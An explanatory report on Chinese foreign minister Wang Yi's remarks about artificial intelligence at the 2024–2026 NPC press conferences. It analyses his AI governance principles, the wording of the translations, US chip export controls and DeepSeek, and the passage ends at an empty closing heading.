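# Wang Yi's remarks on artificial intelligence at the annual NPC press conferences

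## What are the March press conferences, and when has AI come up in them?

Every March the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in Beijing, and during the session the foreign minister holds a press conference for Chinese and foreign reporters. Wang Yi took the questions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, as he had in most earlier years. The questions cover all of Chinese foreign policy. One was about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026.

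Wang's two main answers on AI are each about 300 words long in English. In 2024 he set out three principles for governing AI. In 2025 he answered a question about competition with the United States after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Both answers state a government position, so it helps to know how much authority Wang had and how much of the press conferences was planned.

### Wang's office

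The transcripts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs list Wang's party post before his government post. He sits on the Political Bureau of the Communist Party's Central Committee (the Politburo, one of the party's highest bodies), where the party leadership makes collective decisions, and he runs the diplomatic service as foreign minister. Neither post makes him the author of China's AI policy, and he does not claim to be. In the official transcript *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2024), he credits Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, with the "top-level design" of the country's diplomacy and says his ministry's job is to implement it. He was blunter in *State Councilor and Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2021), where he attributes all the major decisions in Chinese diplomacy to the leadership of the Central Committee.

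His 2024 answer on AI followed the same pattern. He referred reporters to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of China's position that Xi had put forward the previous October, and summarised its main concerns. He also promised that China would submit a draft resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, a task within his own ministry's remit. Other bodies are mostly responsible for AI rules inside China. When a new AI safety framework came out in September 2026, the ministry's spokesperson credited it to the "relevant authorities", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

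### How the event works

Wang took 21 questions in 90 minutes in 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025) shows 23 questions in 90 minutes, and the ministry's 2026 transcript of the same title shows 21 in 80. Each exchange therefore averages about four minutes. Mainland Chinese outlets such as CCTV, Xinhua and People's Daily ask about two in five of the questions. Foreign agencies and broadcasters ask most of the rest, and their spread across Russia, Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the West appears deliberate. Hong Kong's Phoenix TV gets a question every year.

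How the ministry picks the questions is less clear. *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, calls the event "pre-scripted" but doesn't describe how questions are collected or approved. The transcripts also suggest scripting but don't prove it. CCTV, the state broadcaster, asked the first question at every event from 2021 to 2026, usually a general one about the year's diplomacy. In 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, a Russian state outlet came second and asked about Russia. Qin Gang, who was foreign minister in March 2023, produced a copy of the constitution at that year's event and said he had brought it because he knew Taiwan would come up (*Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, 2023), though a press office could have predicted that question without seeing it in advance.

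Reporters do ask some awkward questions. The Straits Times asked Qin about "wolf warrior diplomacy", an unflattering label for combative Chinese diplomats, and CNN asked Wang in 2025 whether President Trump's withdrawal from international bodies gave China an opening. The ministry most likely knows the topics beforehand, and perhaps the wording, but allows some questions it would not have written.

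Because the answers are prepared, they are also useful as evidence of policy. Wang speaks in numbered points and repeats set formulas from year to year, such as the three principles for relations with the United States (mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, win-win cooperation) that he gave in 2024, 2025 and 2026. He also makes concrete announcements. In 2024 he named six European countries whose citizens could enter China without a visa from 14 March. The ministry posts an English text the same evening. Readers are right to take his words as the government's, but the answers reveal almost nothing about doubts or disagreements behind the position.

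The event became somewhat more important in 2024, when China ended the press conference that the premier, the head of government, used to give at the same session. Li Keqiang, for example, gave one on 11 March 2022 (*Premier Li Keqiang Meets the Press*, 2022). Chatham House concludes that Wang is now the most senior official who speaks to the international media at the session.

Wang's press conference therefore ranks higher in importance than it did, mostly because reporters have one fewer senior official to quote. It has also become shorter. Shi and Wong, reporting for the South China Morning Post, described a two-hour session with nearly 20 questions in 2019. The event ran for 100 minutes in 2021 and 110 in 2023, then for 90, 90 and 80 minutes after the premier's press conference ended. Wang has not taken over the premier's subjects. He gets a question or two on the economy, as he did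 before 2024, and answers as a diplomat, talking about open markets and visa rules.

### AI in the transcripts, year by year

Technology came up at these press conferences before AI did. In 2019 Phoenix TV asked about Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecoms company Huawei whom Canada had arrested at the request of the United States. Wang replied that the case was a deliberate political move, and he defended the right of all countries to "climb up the technology ladder" (*State Councilor and Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2019). AI had come up by 2021, when Wang mentioned it briefly in answering China-Arab TV on relations with the Arab states. He listed it with 5G, aviation and aerospace among the fields where cooperation was thriving.

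In 2022 Wang spoke by video link, according to a caption in Xinhua's *Chinese FM meets press on foreign policy, relations* (2022). AI did not come up, but he called on countries to tear down "small yards with high fences", a metaphor for tight restrictions on selected technologies. He applied the same metaphor to AI two years later.

Qin Gang, not Wang, held the March 2023 press conference, which DW's *China warns US of potential for 'conflict and confrontation'* (2023) reported as Qin's first as China's top diplomat. Qin took 14 questions and did not mention AI, so any AI remark attributed to Wang at the March 2023 NPC press conference has the wrong date or the wrong speaker.

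The record since then fits in a small table.

| Date | Outlet | Question | What Wang said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | Phoenix TV | China's position on cooperation between major countries on AI | Principles for governing AI, a warning against technology barriers, help for developing countries |
| 7 March 2025 | CGTN | DeepSeek and competition with the United States in science and technology | Chinese innovation under outside pressure, and sharing its results |
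| 7 March 2025 | News Agency of Nigeria | How China will carry out its commitments to Africa | AI industries, in a list of new sources of growth for Africa |
| 8 March 2026 | None | None on AI | Nothing |

CGTN is the international arm of Chinese state television and Phoenix TV is based in Hong Kong, so no foreign outlet asked Wang about AI at any of the three events. Bloomberg came closest in 2024, when it asked about US trade and technology restrictions, but Wang did not mention AI in his answer. The Nigerian question was about Africa in general, and Wang brought up AI himself.

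Wang did not bring up AI in March 2026. The closest passage in the transcript is his reply to People's Daily about protectionism, in which he accused "a certain country" of pushing "economic and technological decoupling", meaning the separation of economies and technologies that now depend on each other. He compared this to putting out a fire with kindling. Qin had made the same complaint about technological decoupling in 2023, quoting American university presidents against it.

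Another passage comes closer to AI in Chinese than in English. Looking ahead to the November 2026 summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, Wang promised to promote "digital, smart and green development". The bilingual text in the Yunnan Foreign Affairs Office's *中共中央政治局委员、外交部长王毅就“中国外交政策和对外关系”回答中外记者提问* (2026) has 智能化 where the English has "smart". The Chinese word means roughly "making intelligent" and shares its root with 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). A generous reader could count that as an allusion to AI, but the passage doesn't address how anyone should govern the technology.

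None of this shows that China's policy on AI had changed. The agenda that day was crowded, with the United States and Israel striking Iran, Trump about to visit Beijing, and China in a dispute with Japan over Taiwan. AI has never had a fixed place among the twenty or so questions, and its absence is weak evidence about policy. It did not come up at the March 2023 press conference, yet Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative seven months later. When a reporter asked the ministry about AI on 15 September 2026, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to Xinhua. Wang had used almost the same words in 2024.

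However, if the ministry does arrange the questions, it chose to leave AI out. Wang also did not raise AI himself when he discussed Africa, global governance and the new five-year plan, where it would have fitted easily. This suggests that AI was a lower priority that day than in the two previous years. But one day's agenda is weak evidence about policy, and the September briefing is better evidence of continuity.

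### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which readers often link to Wang, does not appear in the English transcripts of his press conferences in 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025 or 2026. In 2024 he said that AI "should always be placed under human control", with steady improvement in interpretability and predictability (how well people can see why a system does what it does and foresee what it will do). The similar meaning probably explains the confusion. Translators do not always render the Chinese stock phrase, 安全、可靠、可控, the same way, so the English transcripts alone cannot rule out that he said something similar in Chinese.

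The formula predates both of Wang's main AI answers and comes from more senior leaders. Xi told a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018 that the technology must be safe, reliable and controllable, and he repeated the formula at another such session in April 2025. Premier Li Qiang used it when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, four months after Wang's answer to Phoenix TV. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reports that Li called for governance frameworks and technical standards that would ensure "safe, reliable and controllable AI development".

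Guo also used it at the September 2026 briefing, when asked about recent calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. Guo replied that China was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent misuse and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

The phrase is therefore standard party and government language that any official may repeat. Wang may well have used it in another speech, but attributing it to him requires a date and an occasion, and the English record of the March press conferences provides neither. The words to quote from that record are "human control".

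## What did Wang Yi ask for in March 2024?

On 7 March 2024, a Phoenix TV reporter said governments were competing to put forward plans for governing AI, and asked where China stood on cooperation between major countries. Wang called such cooperation vital in half a sentence near the end, but spent most of his answer on what AI governance should achieve, who should run it and what developing countries should get from it.

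Wang's answer exists in two official versions, the ministry's English transcript and a Chinese text from Xinhua, which Zhengzhou Daily (2024) printed the next morning. They match closely, but in a few places the translation changes how much he seems to ask for.

### Development, security and the brakes

Wang began by saying that AI had entered a stage of explosive growth and that development and security deserve equal emphasis. This formula does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that Chinese policy advisers often quote a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. For anyone who believes this, slowing down is a security risk, so "equal emphasis" favours development.

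In the English text, he then said that people should embrace new things, but that "brakes should be checked before setting off". The Chinese is 装好刹车再上路, roughly "fit the brakes properly, then take to the road". This sounds more cautious, because the brakes still have to be installed before the car can leave, whereas the English implies that the car already has them. Taken literally, the Chinese would make safeguards a condition of releasing AI at all. Wang probably didn't mean it so strictly, since Chinese companies were already offering chatbots to the public and he didn't name anyone to check the safeguards.

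Wang's opening formula and his second principle both use the word 安全 (*anquan*), translated as "security" in the first and "safety" in the second. English readers therefore see a distinction that the Chinese wording doesn't make. Sheehan explains that *anquan* can refer to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, to the cybersecurity of models or to the control of politically sensitive content. The translators' choice of word isn't a reliable guide to which meaning is intended. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* (2023), noticed that the English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative had "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and suggested that China might be moving towards more pragmatic concerns. Less than five months later, Wang's translators used "safety" again.

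### "A force for good"

The first principle has a plainer name in Chinese, 确保有益 ("ensure that it is beneficial"). Wang gave four tests for it, some much more specific than others.

Wang asked that AI serve the welfare of all humanity, but most real systems help some people and hurt others. Software that lets a factory run with half its staff is good for the owners and perhaps the customers, but bad for the workers it replaces. Wang didn't say how to weigh those effects or who should do it.

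Wang also asked for AI to conform to ethics and norms. The Chinese text has "human ethical norms", which suggests a single set shared by everyone. Yet the Initiative calls for full respect for differences in national policy and practice, which could in effect let each government apply its own ethics. Huang points out that a Chinese position paper of 2022 also called for regulation to suit "national conditions".

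International law is the firmest of the four tests because many of its rules are written down and states already argue over them. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, applies whether a person or a program picks the target. But no treaty specifically about AI was in force in March 2024, so this test gave little guidance on questions such as how thoroughly a company should examine a model before releasing it.

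Finally, Wang asked that AI keep with "the trend of human civilization". The Chinese wording is more loaded because it refers to the direction of civilisation's *progress* (文明进步方向). Someone has to decide what counts as progress, and any government can say that its own system is leading it. It is hard to think of a product that would pass the other three tests but fail this one.

### "Ensure safety"

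The second principle has the most technical content. Wang asked for human control, interpretability, predictability and plans for assessing and controlling risk.

Human control means that people decide what a system may do and can stop it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In November 2024, eight months after Wang's answer, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control them. The agreement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research group concerned with catastrophic AI risk. The memo also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

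The demand for human control predates 2024. Sheehan traces it to September 2021, when an expert committee under China's science ministry listed it among six ethical norms for AI. He contrasts it with the older formula "safe, reliable and controllable", which in his reading long referred mainly to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Human control is about the behaviour of the systems themselves and is a central concern of AI safety researchers.

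Interpretability matters when, for example, a bank's model rejects a loan application. Staff should be able to tell whether the model used the applicant's income or something irrelevant, such as the postcode. Predictability matters most in situations a system's makers did not test. A driverless car that stops for pedestrians in trials should also stop for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

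Wang asked for interpretability and predictability to improve constantly, which was realistic because nobody had fully achieved either. The UN's advisory body on AI wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that no one understands all of AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve. Human control is therefore partly a research problem, which a government can't solve just by requiring it.

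A recent Chinese example of risk assessment was the set of security requirements for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, that a national standards committee published on 29 February 2024, a week before the press conference. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, companies have to check at least 4,000 samples of training data, of which 96% must comply. They also have to test the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, with a pass rate of 90%. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else.

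These numbers are precise, but most of them do not measure human control. The risks in the standard include discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values", and Concordia AI judges that the document is mainly about social stability and content moderation. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) is harsher, and concludes that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety puts political security first. Under a later standard, developers need at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that cover 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Two named none and praised government policy instead, while the third named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

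That fairly describes much of the testing, but it doesn't fit Wang's sentence well. He explained *anquan* through control, interpretability and predictability, none of which has much to do with censorship. He was most likely talking about how AI systems behave, although most of China's rules for checking them at the time were about content.

### "Ensure fairness"

Wang wanted an international institution for governing AI under the UN framework, but he did not describe its members, powers or budget. He added that every country should be able to take part in AI's development on equal terms and "share in its benefits fairly". The Chinese wording is stronger because it repeats the word for "equal" (平等参与、平等受益, "participate equally, benefit equally"). Equal benefit promises much more than a fair share, which could still leave more for the countries that paid for the research and the data centres.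 Wang did not indicate how equal benefit would be achieved.

Another answer that morning, to a Xinhua question about the international order, makes his idea of equal participation clearer. Wang said it was unacceptable for some countries to be at the table while others "can only be on the menu", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

He also promised to help bridge the AI divide (智能鸿沟), the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Access alone does not close this gap, since a poor country whose people use foreign chatbots every day may still have no large data centre, few engineers who could adapt a model to local languages and no regulator able to test one. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, attribute part of the gap to the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models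 in a few places, which makes it harder for other countries to start and leaves them dependent on a handful of states and large firms. They also warn against treating developing countries as one group, and they put Pacific and Caribbean island states in a separate category.

Wang called for technology sharing and capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. He promised a draft resolution to advance both, which the General Assembly later adopted, as the ministry confirms in *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024).

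### What came from the Initiative

Wang said that the Global AI Governance Initiative had already set out China's position, and most of his answer comes from it. Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, about two weeks before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has eleven points, which Wang cut to three.

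| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Wang, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Development and security | Equal emphasis | Equal emphasis |
| Human control, interpretability, predictability | Developers should ensure the first and improve the others | Same goals, with no mention of developers |
| Risk | Testing by level of risk, with stricter or looser management to match | Plans to assess and control risks |
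| Fairness | Between countries, and no bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Between countries only |
| UN institution | Support for discussions on establishing one | One should be set up |
| Military AI, privacy, open-source models | A position on each | Nothing |

Wang went further than the Initiative only in the row on the UN institution. The difference also appears in Chinese. The Initiative's original wording, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN commission on science and technology, supports "discussing the establishment" (讨论成立) of a body, while Wang said that countries "should establish" (应成立) one. The stronger wording may have been deliberate, since these answers are prepared and the ministry printed it in both languages, though a minister can shorten a phrase without announcing a new policy.

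Wang was vaguer about safety. The Initiative makes "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build AI, responsible for meeting its safety goals. Wang repeated the goals but didn't say who was responsible for meeting them. His technical terms are the same as the Initiative's in Chinese, although the translators wrote "explainability" in 2023 and "interpretability" in 2024.

The grouping into three principles, the mention of brakes, and the promise of a resolution were new. Wang also applied the American phrase "small yard, high fence" to AI, whereas the Initiative had objected more generally to exclusive groups and coercive measures.

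### How analysts read it

Accounts published at the time emphasized different parts of the answer. Shortly before midnight on 7 March, the ministry published a separate summary, *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), with all three principles in the headline. *Foreign Minister Says Beijing Ready to Work With Other Countries on AI* (2024), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, opens with China's willingness to cooperate and Wang's warning against technological barriers. *Wang Yi weighs in on AI* (2024), from the consultancy Trivium China, lists the proposed UN body as the first of two "interesting pronouncements".

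Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, focused mostly on the second principle. In its newsletter, it described the three-part formula as new and the inclusion of safety as a strong signal of government attention. It also expected tensions between the United States and China to slow, and perhaps prevent, cooperation on AI risks, even where both countries would benefit.

But the same issue of AI Safety in China found that the NPC session as a whole had sent a mixed signal on AI, and not a strong one on safety. The Government Work Report, which sets national priorities for the year, introduced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy but did not mention AI safety or large models. The NPC Standing Committee's report contained no plan to work on a national AI law in 2024. Many of the delegates' proposals were about development, including a call by the chairman of the speech-recognition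 company iFlytek for a plan to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks).

The work report is the better guide to domestic priorities, because ministries have to act on it. Wang was speaking to Chinese and foreign reporters about diplomacy, and his answer mainly shows what China was ready to support abroad. The gap between the two narrowed in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan notes that the call appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief and biosecurity, while the rules on AI-generated content are in another section. He takes this as a sign that the leadership had large-scale dangers in mind, though he says which ones remained unclear.

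### No thresholds, and a forum that suits China

Wang's principles are hard to break because they are so general. He did not say how powerful a system must be before special controls apply, what its developer would have to do, or what would happen to a developer or government that refused. The format partly excuses this, since a few minutes at a press conference leave little room for detail. But the much longer Initiative has no thresholds or penalties either, and the standard of 29 February shows that Chinese officials can write numerical limits when they want them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 later added some of the missing detail on risks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) calls it a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and how to reduce them.

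Without enforcement, a government can sign a principle and carry on as before. Huang's example is from 2021, when China joined a declaration by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, that called for an end to mass surveillance. The pledge would have ruled out China's own surveillance practices.

Critics also see the choice of the UN as self-interested. Developing countries have far more weight there than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich states. Huang argues that China uses the issue to win developing countries' favour while resisting American limits on its chip industry. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with a large bloc of developing countries in UN talks on digital policy to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*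 (2026), from an Australian security institute, warns that the norms China wants to export would ignore human and political rights.

The reply is that the alternatives leave out most of the world. The United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Others besides China have also raised the worry about inequality. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI could widen the gap between countries if they do not cooperate, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). Huang is suspicious of Beijing's motives, but he thinks democracies are obliged to give developing countries a voice, and that it would be worse if those countries were included only in forums that China dominates.

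China stands to gain from a UN forum, but the 118 countries would have the same complaint if it didn't. The harder problem is that such a forum might not deliver the safety Wang asked for. The Initiative calls for wide participation and decisions by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could hold up any binding limit on AI, and the governments with the most advanced systems have the most to lose from one. Wang asked for brakes before the journey and an equal say for every country, but he did not explain what should happen if the countries can't agree.

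## What did he say about competition with the United States, and was he right?

The United States had been restricting China's access to AI chips for 17 months when Wang proposed a UN body for AI in March 2024. He attacked the restrictions that day and again in 2025. Much of what he said was rhetoric, but he also made four claims about cause and effect, and there is now good evidence on three of them.

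### The yard and the fence

Chinese officials use the phrase "small yard, high fence" to criticize American policy, but it began as an American description of that policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it to argue that the controls were modest, since the government would restrict only a few technologies that matter for national security (the small yard), though it would guard those strictly (the high fence).

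US export controls centre on the chips that train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The US Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data more slowly, which it could sell to China without a licence. A year later the department dropped the data-speed threshold, so the H800 needed a licence too.

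Since then, policy has moved in both directions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, which cover the H800 |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
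| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, with a 25% tariff |
| May 2026 | Guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The May 2026 guidance was awkward for Washington. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap during which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without a licence. Trump officials disputed whether the gap existed.

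The November rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts rented computing power and makes the controls too broad to call a "small yard". According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is about 760 H200s, and large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of such chips or more. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the department sees a high risk that companies there will divert chips to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

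### The 2024 warning

In his answer to Phoenix TV, Wang said that building a "small yard, high fence" in AI "would result in mistakes with historic consequences", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His reasons were that such attempts could not block other countries' technological development, would fragment industrial and supply chains, and would weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks.

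China Daily's *Wang Yi warns against creating AI barriers* gives the phrase as "a new historic mistake" instead, which implies that the earlier restrictions were mistakes too. It also reports him as saying that the approach "hinders" technological development, while in the ministry's version he says the approach cannot block it. Both could be true, because the approach could slow development without stopping it.

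Wang did not name the United States in that answer, but he did when Bloomberg asked about American trade and technology restrictions. He recalled Biden's assurance, at his summit with Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, that the United States did not seek to contain China or decouple from it, and said the United States had not kept these promises. He said the US sanctions list had reached "bewildering levels of unfathomable absurdity". He also asked how competition could be fair if the United States reserved the most valuable stages of production for itself and left the lower-value ones to China. In his view, then, the controls are meant to hold back a poorer country, whatever their stated purpose.

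### From the atomic bomb to DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that matched a leading OpenAI model on several mathematics and coding tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. Six weeks later a CGTN reporter asked Wang about DeepSeek, adding that "some say" the United States could not accept China getting ahead in science and technology.

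Wang presented DeepSeek as the latest in a series of Chinese achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites and continued with the space programme, 5G and quantum computing. The early examples fit his argument, since China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, four years after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts. But the bomb was a state project, while DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund.

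Wang then delivered the line that most people remember, "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", and a matching one about suppression and innovation. Both follow the pattern of an older slogan, "wherever there is oppression, there is resistance", which China wrote into its part of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with the United States. Wang added that the fiercest storm would launch Chinese technology skyward like Nezha, a boy hero of Chinese mythology. An animated film about Nezha had just become the most successful Chinese film ever made.

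He repeated that a small yard with a high fence cannot suppress innovation, and said that decoupling would lead only to "self-isolation". He said science and technology should be wealth that everyone shares, not an "iron curtain". He ended by offering to share the results of Chinese innovation with more countries, citing a capacity-building plan and an open-science initiative.

Wang did not mention human control or the risks of AI in his answer. This is weak evidence that he cared less about them than in 2024, because CGTN hadn't asked about either and he cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers both.

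He was blunter the same day when answering Reuters about tariffs. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said no country should "fantasize that it can suppress China" and still have good relations with it.

### Stopping and slowing

Wang was right that the fence could not block other countries' development. The controls have not stopped Chinese AI. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The article is pessimistic, yet even a nine-month gap would be small after four years of controls.

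It was also an easy claim to get right, because a policy can fail to stop a rival and still do it great harm. The clearest evidence of harm is in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites; the problem is the chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Both articles attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to the export controls.

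The 7% figure compares two sites, though, and Chinese companies also use computers in other countries. A South China Morning Post report, summarised by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put their overseas cloud capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the United States moved to restrict this kind of access. Chinese labs have therefore kept up partly by renting American chips, so their success so far doesn't show that they could keep up if US restrictions had no gaps.

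Beijing also caused some of the shortage. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so the stored chips have more than half the processing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad.

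DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complicated Wang's argument in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, when he said that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. The controls very probably slowed China down, though their effect on its models is hard to separate from the effects of differences in spending and Beijing's own import policy.

### Blockade and breakthrough

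Wang's slogan fits DeepSeek better than critics sometimes admit. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, the chips with deliberately slow connections. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time. With unrestricted chips, they would have had much less reason to do this.

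DeepSeek's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, though newspapers often gave it as the cost of the whole model.

Other parts of the story fit the slogan less well. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text, which saves computing power on any chip, restricted or not. Labs outside China had used this method for years. DeepSeek's parent also owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, bought before the controls. The best-known breakthrough also happened where the blockade was weakest, since the H800s were available through a gap in the first American rule.

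Huawei is a harder test because the controls affect it more directly. It has responded by linking many more chips into single systems, and in September 2026 it presented a faster schedule for its next ones. In December TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, reported that DeepSeek was already running live traffic on Huawei's chips. That is progress, although answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training a new model. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit what it most needs to expand production.

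Pressure did produce innovation, but it hasn't made up for the missing chips. Beijing still seems to believe the slogan, since it is adding its own blockade by limiting H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips are taking over the home market.

### The American case

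US officials say the controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from helping China's military and to keep the United States ahead. They were not trying to stop all Chinese AI. The military concern is that the same chip can run a shopping assistant or pick out targets in satellite images, and a seller can't know which it will do. Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, rather than the lead of a couple of generations it had once accepted. By that standard, a lead of several months and a large advantage in computing power are a partial success.

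But Washington has weakened its own argument. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of 272,000 AI chips to Chinese customers, including some on the Pentagon's list of companies that assist China's military, according to Bloomberg data in ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). If those chips are a military danger, a 25% tariff does not make them safer. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for selling on commercial grounds, saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Days after he resigned, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

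China's reply has hardly changed since Wang gave it. The day after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. He called this "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The complaint about stretching national security is fair. The rule applies to any company with a Chinese parent, whether it makes weapons or video games, and Morrison Foerster describes the wider aim as limiting China's frontier AI for civilian as well as military purposes. The military concern may still be valid, but the controls also hold back ordinary economic development, as Wang said in 2024.

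### Do the controls make AI more dangerous?

Wang didn't explain how chip restrictions would weaken the world's ability to handle risks. The most plausible route is mistrust. If each government thinks the other is trying to cripple it, neither will want to show the other how its most capable models failed a safety test.

So far, the dispute has not prevented talks. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that they met in Shenzhen in November, three days after Washington announced its new rule, and that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. Talks might have started earlier or gone further without the controls, but nobody can show this.

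Supporters of the controls can also reverse Wang's argument. A country with a large lead can take a few extra months to test a dangerous model before release, while a country level with its rival may not risk the delay. This reasoning holds only if the leader uses the time for testing. Of Wang's four claims, this one has the least evidence for or against it.

### Two supply chains

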